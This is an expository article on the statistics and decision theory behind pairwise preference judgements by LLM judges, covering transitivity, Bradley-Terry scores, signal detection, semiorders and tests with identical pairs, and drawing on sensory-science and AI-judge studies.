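# When pairwise preference judgements by AI systems support consistent conclusions about sameness, difference and rank

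## What a pairwise judgement says and what is concluded from it

A pairwise judgement answers a question about two items shown together, most often which one is better. Large language models now make many such judgements, on material ranging from jokes to business reports. For example, a user asks three chatbots why the sky is blue, and another language model compares their answers two at a time, picking the better one. It picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. A reader may conclude that A and B differ in quality, that A is better than B, that the three answers rank in the order A, B, C, and perhaps that A is much better than C, since C lost both its comparisons.

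The model returned only three letters. If it had picked C over A in the last comparison, no ranking would fit all three choices, though each would look as sound as before. A tie, meaning an answer of "no preference" or "equal", may mean that B and C are equally good, that the model missed a difference between them, or that the prompt encouraged it to abstain.

The term "judge" covers the language model, its prompt, its settings and its required answer format, because a change in any of them can change the verdict. When Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models a reworded prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases.

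### Where people use pairwise judgements

Judges can also score one item at a time or sort a whole list. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) attributes the recent interest in pairwise judgements to their use in automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback.

AA-Briefcase, a current example of model evaluation, tests AI agents on office work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes the test in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Agents work through 91 tasks from simulated business projects and hand in files. A judge then compares two submissions for the same task, either on depth of analysis or on how professional the result looks, and returns a winner or a tie. Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models and converts the results into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess.

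In training, the judge compares two of a model's answers to the same request. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the winner, often by using a reward model, which gives each answer a single score.

Researchers also use pairwise questions to describe what a model itself appears to prefer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, along with factual questions about city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. By "preference" they mean only that the choices look as if an ordering produced them, which implies nothing about the mechanism inside the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used pairwise questions about 3,600 synthetic tasks to study its Claude Mythos Preview. According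 to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, the model's preference for a task rose with the task's difficulty more than that of any other model compared. Anthropic treats such preferences as possibly relevant to a model's welfare, and its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 again includes an assessment of task preferences.

### What a ranking requires

Philosophers and economists have worked out the conditions a set of preferences must meet to yield a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from two relations. Strict preference, written A ≻ B, means that A is better than B. A judge that strictly prefers answer A to answer B cannot also strictly prefer B to A. Indifference, written A ~ B, means that A and B are equal in value, so A ~ B implies B ~ A, and every item is indifferent to itself in this sense. A judge might be indifferent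 between two answers that differ only in one synonym. "At least as good as", written A ≽ B, means that A is either better than B or equal to it in value.

Completeness requires that for every pair of options, either A ≻ B, B ≻ A, or A ~ B. Someone who ranks tea above coffee but has no view on how tea compares with cocoa has incomplete preferences. Having no view differs from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If that person were indifferent, they would judge one loss worse as soon as the other was made slightly smaller, but they probably still could not say which was worse.

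An AI judge's answer format can hide this problem. Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random. A prompt that permits only "A" or "B" still produces an answer for every pair, and that answer looks the same whether the model picked at random or made a firm choice.

Transitivity is the rule that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For example, a judge that prefers a clear answer to a vague one, and the vague one to a false one, must prefer the clear answer to the false one. The rule also covers ties, though judgements can break it across a long series of items if neighbouring items are too alike to tell apart. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) illustrates a violation with a model that must choose a military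 target. Striking target A would make civilians witness deaths, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A morally worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It may give a reasonable argument for each judgement, but because the judgements form a cycle, they don't identify which strike is worst.

A preference that is complete and transitive is a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties. For example, a weak order could place answer A first, B and C tied for second, and D last.

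Numbers can represent any weak order on a finite set of items. To prove this, let each item's score be the number of items, itself included, that it is at least as good as. In the example, A scores 4, B and C score 3 each, and D scores 1. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as every item counted in Y's score, so X cannot have the lower score. If X is strictly better than Y, X scores higher, because X's count also includes X itself, which Y's does not. Completeness guarantees that these cases cover every pair of items, so the scores reproduce the whole ranking. No numbers can represent a strict cycle, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's.

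These numbers represent only the order of the items. The scores 100, 2, 2 and −7 represent the same ranking as 4, 3, 3 and 1, as would any other scores that keep the same order, including ties. The gaps in 4, 3, 3 and 1 therefore don't show that A leads B by half as much as C leads D. Measurement theorists call this an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, so the difference between 41°C and 43°C is the same as the difference between 27°C and 29°C. To construct an interval scale, a researcher needs more information than which item wins each comparison.

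### Four conclusions

The inferences about the three answers on the blue sky ask for more and more structure:

1. **A and B differ.** The judge must respond to the pair in a way that chance would not produce with two copies of one item.
2. **A is better than B.** The judge must also favour A for something in A itself, so that the preference survives a change in features that should not matter, such as which answer comes first.
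3. **A, B and C have a rank order.** The preferences must be complete and transitive over the whole set.
4. **A is better than B by a stated amount.** Some rule must connect the size of the gap to something observable, and the rule must hold across the items.

A judge may reliably tell two translations apart without preferring either, so evidence that it can distinguish them is not evidence that it prefers one. It may also firmly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so firm preferences within pairs do not guarantee a consistent ranking.

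Much everyday use of pairwise judgements relies on the fourth conclusion, often without stating it. To include AA-Briefcase in its general index of model ability, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's Elo rating, divides by 2,000, and gives the result a weight of 15%. Within the formula's range, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 before weighting, whether it separates two weak models or two strong ones, which a ranking alone could not justify.

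A decisive verdict also doesn't show that the gap is large. Yagubyan had the same judges compare pairs of answers and, separately, score each answer from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but both judges still chose winners in the comparisons. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality. However, the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a real difference to appear in the scores.

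### A preference as a probability

A language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same call can return A one time and B the next. The definitions so far do not allow for this, because they give a judge one fixed preference for each pair. Yagubyan therefore defines a judgement as a random draw. The question, the two answers, the prompt and the settings determine the probabilities of "A", "B" and "tie", and each call samples one of these three verdicts.

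In Yagubyan's experiment, two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair. Each judge was unanimous on roughly three pairs in ten, but on eight of the 29 pairs more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan deliberately picked closely matched answers and shuffled their order between calls, so the rate is probably higher than in a typical comparison, and some of it may reflect position rather than chance.

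An AI judge can still reverse its verdict on the same comparison when its randomness is turned down. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) set the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero and ran each comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 4.9% of its verdicts overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed only 0.13% overall. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together, but did not test this. The reversals had a modest effect on the overall result. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top places in all ten runs, because scattered reversals largely average out over hundreds of requests.

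A judge's preference between two items is therefore best written as the probability that it picks A when asked. "A is preferred to B" then means that this probability exceeds one half. If A wins 36 of 50 repeated calls, the estimated probability is 72%, with a margin of error from about 58% to 83%. By Yagubyan's calculation, one answer must win at least 33 of 50 calls for the result to differ significantly from a fair coin at the usual 5% level. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model's distribution over the first word fragment of its answer, which is not possible with human judges. This removes sampling error, but it measures the preference before the model has written any reasoning, which could change its choice.

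The most common way to turn such probabilities into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each item has one score, *s*, and the chance that the judge picks A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A score difference of 1 gives about 73%, because e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the zero point is arbitrary.

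The formula also links the probabilities for different pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2, and A must beat C about 88% of the time. A judge's actual choices may not match this prediction. Bradley-Terry belongs to a family of single-scale models, in which every item has one fixed score and choices vary only through independent noise. In these models, a few verdicts can form a cycle by chance, but the underlying probabilities never do. Tests of transitivity examine whether real judges fit these models.

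Where the model fits, the fourth conclusion has a definite meaning, though a narrower one than people tend to assume. The gap measures how reliably the judge picks A, in units set by the judge's own variability. If two copies of an essay differ only in one spelling mistake and the judge picks the clean copy 99 times in 100, the gap is about 4.6. That is very large on this scale, though a teacher would call the difference trivial. If the judge always picked the clean copy, the implied gap would be infinite. When the items are whole AI models instead of single answers, the variation comes largely from the questions, since one model wins on some and loses on others. An Elo lead then shows how often one model wins on that particular set of questions.

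### Consistency and correctness

Even if a judge's preferences fit a single scale perfectly, the fit does not show what the scale measures. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer, given answers of 300, 200 and 100 words, prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third. These preferences are complete and transitive, with word count as the score. If only the shortest answer is true, the judge still ranks it last.

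A judge's verdicts are consistent if they fit with one another, and correct if they match some standard outside the judge. Wasson and colleagues make the same point about moral choices. They treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of competence they have in mind. A model whose verdicts fit no ranking did not reach them by ranking the moral values at stake, but verdicts that do fit one may still have come from a process with no moral content.

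Measurements also show that a judge's preferences can be transitive without agreeing closely with those of human raters. In *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), language models of that period compared summaries for coherence. Mistral-7B's judgements contained no cycle in 95.1% of the sampled sets of five summaries, compared with about 12% expected from coin flips. Yet it agreed with human raters on only 63.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma-2-9B was slightly less transitive, at 94.8%, but agreed with the raters on 73.8% of pairs.

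Newer models show the same gap. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) ran six judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had rated for ease of reading, and on 200 student essays. No judge produced a strict cycle among three items on either set, but the correlation between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. The absence of cycles is partly due to the counting method. When a judge reversed its verdict after the two texts changed places, the study counted the verdict as a tie, and a tie cannot form part of a strict cycle.

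Their results also include the reverse case, an inconsistent judge that produced a usable ranking. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after the swap in only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two rankings matched the human one almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma reversed its verdict most often on pairs that the teachers had rated nearly alike, and its steadier verdicts on pairs rated far apart were enough to recover the broad order.

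How to check whether a judgement is correct depends on the question. A judgement about which of two cities is larger can be checked against census figures. For school texts the standard is human opinion, which has limits because, as Brocai and Becker point out, a teacher's view of how easy a text is differs from how well pupils understand it. When Anthropic asks which tasks Claude prefers, there is no outside ranking to compare the answers with, but a researcher can test whether the choices stay the same under new wording or a different order, and whether they predict what the model does when it is free to pick its own work.

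## Choosing between "same or different?" and "which is better?"

A researcher who suspects that two answers are equally good can ask a judge whether they are the same or different (a same-different task) or which one is better (a preference task). Food scientists have compared such tests for decades, and found that the same tasters tell the same two foods apart better in some test formats than in others. Signal detection theory explains how this can happen, and lets researchers calculate how strong the evidence from each answer is.

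### Noisy impressions

Engineers developed the theory around the Second World War, partly for radar. A radar receiver generates random electrical noise, so its operator must decide whether a reading is an aircraft or only noise. Psychologists then applied the theory to sight and hearing. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) reviews how food scientists later applied it to taste.

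Suppose a taster compares two lemonades, one slightly sweeter than the other. Each sip produces an impression of sweetness, which the theory treats as a number. The number varies from sip to sip even when the drink stays the same, because saliva dilutes the sugar, the tongue adapts, and the memory of the previous sip is imprecise. Over many sips, the impressions of each drink form a bell curve. In the simplest version of the theory both curves have the same width, and sensitivity is the distance between their centres measured in that width:

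d′ = (average impression of the sweeter drink − average impression of the plainer drink) / standard deviation

At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the taster can only guess. At d′ = 1 they still overlap enough that about one in six sips of the sweeter drink tastes less sweet than an average sip of the plainer one.

For an AI judge, the impression stands for whatever internal quantity drives the answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the theory to language models to measure their performance and does not present it as an explanation of how they work.

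### Two kinds of criterion

Now suppose the taster gets one sample at a time and must say whether it is rancid. The answer depends both on how rancid the sample tastes and on where the taster draws the line between "rancid" and "fresh". Sensory scientists call this line the β-criterion. A taster who worries about missing a bad batch draws it lower than one who worries about a false complaint.

Two rates make it possible to separate the line from the sensitivity. The hit rate, H, is the share of rancid samples that the taster calls rancid. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of fresh samples that the taster calls rancid. From these,

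d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The number c locates the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c means that the taster is reluctant to say "rancid".

In an example from Wichchukit and O'Mahony, a taster has 68% hits and 30% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 0.47 + 0.52, or about 1, and a c close to 0. If the same taster became stricter, the rates might fall to 50% and 16%, and if more lenient, they might rise to 84% and 50%, but d′ would still be about 1. An ROC curve plots hits against false alarms for every possible criterion, and the area under it (AUC) measures sensitivity without assuming bell curves.

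In a same-different task, the taster can use another kind of criterion, the τ-criterion, which is the smallest gap between two impressions that the taster will call "different". Wichchukit and O'Mahony liken it to a yardstick. Like the β-criterion, it varies between people and drifts over time in one person.

### One pair in both tasks

Suppose two items are one unit apart in strength for some judge, so d′ = 1. Strength could be the sweetness of a drink or the politeness of an email.

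Asked which item is stronger, the judge forms an impression of each and picks the larger. The gap between the two impressions averages 1. Because both impressions vary, the gap has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right whenever the gap comes out positive:

P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 76%

Here Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a point. The same formula gives 86% at d′ = 1.5, 92% at d′ = 2 and 98% at d′ = 3. The calculation doesn't use a yardstick, because the judge only has to pick the larger impression.

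Next, ask the same judge whether two items are the same or different, and let its τ be 1.5. In what sensory scientists call the differencing model, the judge answers "different" when the gap exceeds τ in either direction. For a same pair the gap averages 0, so

P("different" for a same pair) = 2 × Φ(−τ / √2) = 2 × Φ(−1.06) ≈ 29%

For a different pair the gap averages d′, so

P("different" for a different pair) = Φ((d′ − τ) / √2) + Φ((−d′ − τ) / √2) = Φ(−0.35) + Φ(−1.77) ≈ 36% + 4% = 40%

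The 4% covers cases in which noise made the weaker item seem much stronger than the other. The judge still correctly answers "different", but for the wrong reason.

When two items differ, this judge picks the stronger one 76% of the time if asked which is better, but answers "same" 60% of the time if asked whether they differ. A researcher who asked only the second question, and only about such pairs, might conclude that the judge cannot tell the items apart. If half the pairs in a test are the same, a "same" answer raises the probability of sameness only from 50% to 54%.

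The rate of "different" answers depends heavily on τ. With τ = 0.5, the same judge would answer "different" to 78% of different pairs and 72% of same pairs. With τ = 3, the rates would be 8% and 3%, although the judge's sensitivity is identical. A same-different test needs same pairs as well as different ones because only the gap between the two rates shows that the judge responds to the difference. Christensen's *Computation of tau and dprime for same different test* documents a software function that estimates both d′ and τ from the four counts ("same" and "different" answers to same and different pairs).

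The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) is for tasks that present one sample at a time. If a researcher applied it to these counts, with 40% as the hit rate and 29% as the false-alarm rate, the result would be about 0.3 instead of 1.

The same-different task also needs far more data here. To have an 80% chance of detecting d′ = 1 at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 30 answers to "which is stronger?" but about 570 same-different answers, half of them to same pairs.

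A judge could also do the same-different task with a β-criterion, by sorting each item into a category and answering "different" when the categories don't match. With d′ = 1 and the boundary halfway between the items, it would answer "different" to 57% of different pairs and 43% of same pairs. Wichchukit and O'Mahony report that people mostly use a yardstick instead. The differencing model fit the results better in same-different tests of orange drinks, raspberry drinks and milks with different amounts of fat. In one experiment, four tasters compared weak salt solution with pure water more than 2,000 times, and none of them switched to categories. But in another experiment, four tasters first labelled each sample as salt or water, and two of them did switch.

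The prompt given to an AI judge may have a similar effect. A judge told to grade two essays before saying whether they differ in quality might compare only the grades and ignore any difference between essays with the same grade. Nobody appears to have tested this with ROC curves, so a d′ computed from an AI judge's same-different answers depends on an untested assumption about how the judge reached them.

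### What a preference adds and leaves out

The right answer to "which is stronger?" follows from the impressions alone, but answering "which is better?" also requires a view of how strength relates to value. Suppose someone likes two cubes of sugar in coffee and finds one cube and three cubes equally disappointing. They can always taste the difference between one cube and three, but when asked which cup is better, they pick each about half the time. A preference test would therefore miss a large difference between the cups.

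A judge forced to choose between A and B also cannot report that they are equal. If it picks each item half the time, the items may be equal in value, or the difference may be too small for the judge to notice. The judge may also have firm preferences that cancel out, such as preferring one chatbot for beginners' questions and another for experts' questions. Or it may have no view and choose at random.

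Adding a "no preference" answer helps, but the judge then needs a yardstick again for how large an advantage must be to count as a preference. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023) work through a small example with three answer categories and counts of 2, 2 and 6. If the middle category is "no preference", two answers favour one item, two are ties and six favour the other item. The estimates are d′ = 0.77 and τ = 0.42, but with only ten answers the 95% interval for d′ extends below zero.

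A reliable preference for A over B implies that the judge distinguishes them somehow, provided that the preference doesn't come from the order of presentation and that the judge shows no such preference between exact copies. But a judge can distinguish A from B without reliably preferring either.

### Why ties do not add up

Unlike equality of value, a judge's ties need not be transitive, because the judge may call two items a tie when they differ only slightly in value.

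The psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated this with a coffee example, which *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) retells. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first cup has one cube, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The person has no preference between any cup and its neighbour. If ties were transitive, the person would also have no preference between the first and last cups, but they prefer the first.

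Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, set out a structure that permits this, called a semiorder. According to a theorem that Suzuki attributes to Scott and Suppes, preferences over a finite set of items form a semiorder exactly when each item can have a value *u*, with a fixed threshold δ, such that

X is preferred to Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) + δ

Let A, B and C have values 0, 0.7 and 1.4, with a threshold of 1. A ties with B, and B ties with C, because each pair is only 0.7 apart. But C beats A, because their difference of 1.4 exceeds the threshold.

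A semiorder involves no randomness, but the pattern remains when noise is added. If the same values are expressed in units of the judge's own variability and τ is 1, the most common verdict for each pair is a tie between A and B (47%), a tie between B and C (47%) and a win for C over A (61%). A researcher who counted this as a failure of transitivity, and so as evidence against a single scale, would be wrong, because the judgements come from a single scale.

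Several conclusions still hold in a semiorder. If C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A, so wins cannot form a cycle. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A and C are at most two thresholds apart. If C beats A and A ties with B, then C is more than one threshold above A and B is at most one threshold above A, so C has a higher value than B even if the judge calls them a tie.

The last rule can recover differences that direct comparison misses. In the example, C beats A and A ties with B, so C's value exceeds B's. C beats A but ties with B, so B's value exceeds A's. Two ties and one win therefore give the complete order, C above B above A. Merging tied items into one group would lose this order and put A and C in the same group, although C beats A.

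### Equal or not comparable

A tie may also mean that the judge cannot rank the items at all. The reasoning about the pyramids and the giant panda, which distinguishes this from equality, is called the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, applies it to a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving, where neither seems better. A small raise improves the accounting career but may still not make it seem better than skydiving. If it doesn't, the original careers were not equal, because improving one of two equal options would make it better than the other. Since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

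Many philosophers conclude that such careers are incomparable. Chang instead argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", in which items are comparable without being better, worse or equal. A second argument for this, which Chang calls the chaining argument, starts with a miserable accounting job that is clearly worse than a good skydiving career. If we improve the job in tiny steps until it is a good one, it seems implausible that any single step could make the two careers incomparable.

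A standard reply is that either one career is better or the two are equal, but people cannot tell which. On this view, a small raise does not settle the matter because people's knowledge is limited. Others reply that "better" is vague, so in hard cases there is no definite fact about whether it applies.

The first of these replies is especially strong for an AI judge's verdicts, because a semiorder can produce the same pattern. If the original accounting career has a value of 0, skydiving 0.7 and the better-paid accounting career 1.4, a judge with a threshold of 1 prefers the better-paid accounting career to the original and ties both with skydiving. Yet every item has a definite value, and no two are incomparable.

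A second raise gives a stronger test. Suppose the judge prefers each higher salary to the one below it. In a semiorder, skydiving then cannot tie with both the lowest-paid and the highest-paid versions of the other job, because these are more than two thresholds apart. If it ties with both, a single fixed threshold cannot explain the ties. This test is still not conclusive, because a judge may need a larger advantage to choose between two different careers than between two salaries for the same job. A researcher can at least let the judge answer "equal" and "cannot compare" separately, then test with small improvements whether the judge uses the two answers differently.

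### Sensitivity and criterion in language models

Cacioli tested whether a language model's temperature works like a criterion. In experiments with people, rewarding one answer shifts their criterion without changing their sensitivity. Temperature changes how readily a model gives less probable answers, so it might act the same way. Cacioli put 8,000 factual questions to three small models at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. The analysis used the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer as the evidence, and measured how well this separated correct answers from wrong ones.

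The comparison with rewards failed because temperature affected AUC as well as the criterion. From the lowest setting to the highest, AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, and the criterion became less lenient. The higher AUC did not mean that the models' answers were more accurate. The base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no training in following instructions, answered 59% of one question set correctly at the lowest temperature and 34% at the highest. A reward offered to a taster leaves the drink unchanged, but temperature changes the model's answer as well as its confidence in that answer.

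Prompts didn't control the criterion independently of sensitivity either. A prompt that asked for caution made two of the models refuse 8% and 11% of questions, barely moved the criterion, and reduced sensitivity. Instruction training came closer to changing only the criterion. At a temperature of 1, the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B had similar sensitivity (1.45 and 1.39), but their criteria differed by 0.48.

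Cacioli also found that the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in every condition. This violates the simple d′ formula's assumption of equal widths, so the study used a version that allows for unequal widths. The absolute values deserve little weight, because the automatic scoring missed about 30% of correct answers and log-probability reflects fluency as well as truth. The models were also small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters.

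Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion*, built a test in which the strength of the evidence does not depend on the model. Each question describes an object that needs to return to normal and asks whether using a given tool is wise. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much each action helps, from −3 to +3, and the right answer is "Yes" when the score is above zero. The slope of a model's "Yes" rate against this score measures its sensitivity, and the score at which the fitted rate crosses one half measures its criterion.

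Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion was much less closely related to size. Two releases of Mistral-Small with the same number of parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion the study could measure well, 18 answered "Yes" less often than the rule warranted.

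Some of that reluctance was only a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant "act". In four of 16 models, the preference for "No" accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance. A same-different task has the same weakness, since a judge could favour the word "same". Asking half the time whether the items are the same and half the time whether they differ would expose a preference for "Yes" or "No" as an answer.

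The researchers also moved the criterion deliberately. They added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations to make the model more ready to act, then trained the original model on the altered copy's answers. In four models, this training shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity.

Unlike both of these experiments, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to compare two items, using a normal prompt and a stricter one that made ties more likely. In some pairs, the answers were worded differently but met the same requirements. In others, one answer met one more requirement. With the normal prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose a winner in 25.8% of the comparisons between equally good answers and found the better answer in 94% of the unequal pairs. With the stricter prompt, it never chose a winner between equally good answers, but it found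 the better answer in only 50% of the unequal pairs and called the rest ties.

A longer yardstick would produce this pattern, but so would a prompt that made the judge worse at telling answers apart. Usami and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish the two. Their results on 102 benchmark tasks, with two comparisons per task and prompt, point in both directions:

| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Invalid |
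|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, normal | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, normal | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 |

The strict prompt reduced both correct and wrong choices for Qwen2.5-32B, as would happen if the model required a larger difference before choosing. For Qwen3.6-35B, wrong choices rose slightly. Requiring a larger difference would not by itself cause that, but the rise is small enough that it could be chance.

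Comparing judges at their default settings can therefore mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that one judge can detect more real changes than another at their default thresholds and still be worse once the thresholds are matched. For example, a judge with d′ = 1 and a lenient criterion might have 84% hits and 50% false alarms, while a judge with d′ = 1.5 and a strict criterion has 50% hits and 7% false alarms. At a 7% false-alarm rate, the lenient judge would detect only about 31% of the real changes.

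### Matching the task to the conclusion

To show that two items differ in a known respect, a researcher should name that respect and make the judge choose between the items, for example by asking which email is more polite or which summary contains more errors. This needs the fewest answers and doesn't depend on how large a difference the judge requires before calling two items different. If the difference could be anything, as when a company wants to know whether a new model's answers have changed at all, the same-different task fits better. It should include pairs of identical items and use both wordings of the question.

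To show that one item is better, or to rank a whole set, a researcher must ask for preferences. If the judge may answer "tie", the ranking method should treat ties as small or undetected differences and use comparisons with other items to order the tied ones.

Sameness is the hardest conclusion to support, and requires the researcher to decide how large a difference to ignore. If the limit for politeness is d′ = 0.5, a judge forced to choose between two emails that differ by exactly that much would pick the more polite one 64% of the time. The researcher can then claim that two emails are nearly equal in politeness for this judge if, after enough comparisons, the whole confidence interval for the share of choices going to one email lies between 36% and 64%. To claim that the emails are equally good, the researcher would also have to set a limit for preferences and check that opposite preferences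 on different kinds of request are not cancelling out.

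## Checking for preferences between identical items

A researcher can measure how often a judge states a baseless preference by showing it two exact copies of an item and asking which is better, with a tie allowed. The copies cannot differ in quality, so "tie" is the only correct answer and choosing either copy is a false preference. The check therefore needs no human ratings.

How often a judge picks a winner between identical items affects how strong the evidence from its verdict on two different items is. If it picks a winner in 30% of identical pairs, a single win for answer A over answer B is weak evidence that the judge responded to a difference between the answers, but the same win is much stronger evidence if that rate is only 1%.

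### False preferences in consumer research

People often claim to prefer one of two identical products. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested more than 2,000 consumers with pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. With potato chips, only about 30% chose "no preference". Placing that option first, second or third on the answer sheet made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of it raised the share to as much as 60%. Jeon and colleagues did not always find the 40-20-40 split reported in earlier work, in which 40% prefer one sample, 20% have no preference and 40% prefer the other.

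Later studies found similar behaviour. In Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, most consumers stated preferences between identical samples of chips, orange juice and cookies. In Lam, King and colleagues (2015), *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, 100 consumers took three kinds of test that included identical samples, and fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in each. The rate also varies between countries. In Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), *Biases in paired preference tests*, 24% of 96 Americans and 9% of 192 Japanese people chose "no preference" when served identical grapefruit juices.

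Some of these preferences may be honest reports of noisy impressions. People may also assume that a researcher who asks which sample they prefer expects them to pick one. Kim and colleagues use identical pairs to measure this kind of pressure, which psychologists call a demand characteristic.

Kim and colleagues also found slightly fewer false preferences when people rated how much they liked each sample and the researchers inferred the preference from the two ratings. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which the researchers attribute to its small number of categories. With fewer categories, two slightly different impressions are more likely to get the same rating, but small real differences would also be hidden.

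### Using identical pairs as a comparison rate

People state preferences even between identical products, so a test of two different products needs a baseline rate for comparison. According to *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014), Ennis and Ennis proposed the term "identicality norm" for the share of people who state a preference between identical samples in a given product category.

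Suppose 200 people compare two new grapefruit juices. Ninety prefer the first, 90 prefer the second, and 20 have no preference. Neither juice wins, but the small number of ties may still carry information. If the tasters are American, Hasegawa and colleagues' figure of 24% predicts that identical juices would produce counts of 76, 76 and 48. A chi-squared test takes the gap between each observed and expected count, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

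χ² = (90 − 76)² / 76 + (90 − 76)² / 76 + (20 − 48)² / 48 ≈ 21.5

A value above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level, so these tasters probably can tell the juices apart and fall into two groups with opposite tastes. If the tasters are Japanese, the expected counts based on the 9% figure are 91, 91 and 18, and the same answers show no sign of a difference (χ² ≈ 0.2). Comparing answers with the norm can therefore reveal opposite preferences that cancel out, but only if the norm comes from the same population as the tasters.

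The calculation also treats the norm as exact. If 15 of 50 people choose "no preference" between identical samples, the true rate could be from about 18% to 45%. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues found that the test Ennis and Ennis proposed too often reports a difference that doesn't exist, unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They identify two other tests that work well with samples of the usual size.

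Another method, described by Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015) in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, fits identical and real pairs together to estimate d′ and the yardstick τ. For identical samples d′ is 0, so the rate of ties depends only on τ, and a rate of 30% puts τ at about 0.55. With that τ, two products with a d′ of 0.5 should produce about 49% preferences for the stronger one, 23% for the weaker one and 28% ties. The share of ties is barely lower than for identical pairs, so most of the information is in how unevenly the preferences divide.

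Researchers can instead remove everyone who states a preference between identical samples. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, warn that this leaves far fewer participants. It would have removed about seven in ten of Jeon and colleagues' potato chip tasters. Sung and colleagues lost fewer people when some answer options were about buying the product rather than liking it.

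### Exact copies and AI judges

Usami and colleagues call an AI judge's preference between exact copies "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark. They require the judge to show that it prefers one copy over another less than 5% of the time, and also to find the better answer in most pairs where one exists. They don't use the rate of preferences between copies as a norm for real pairs.

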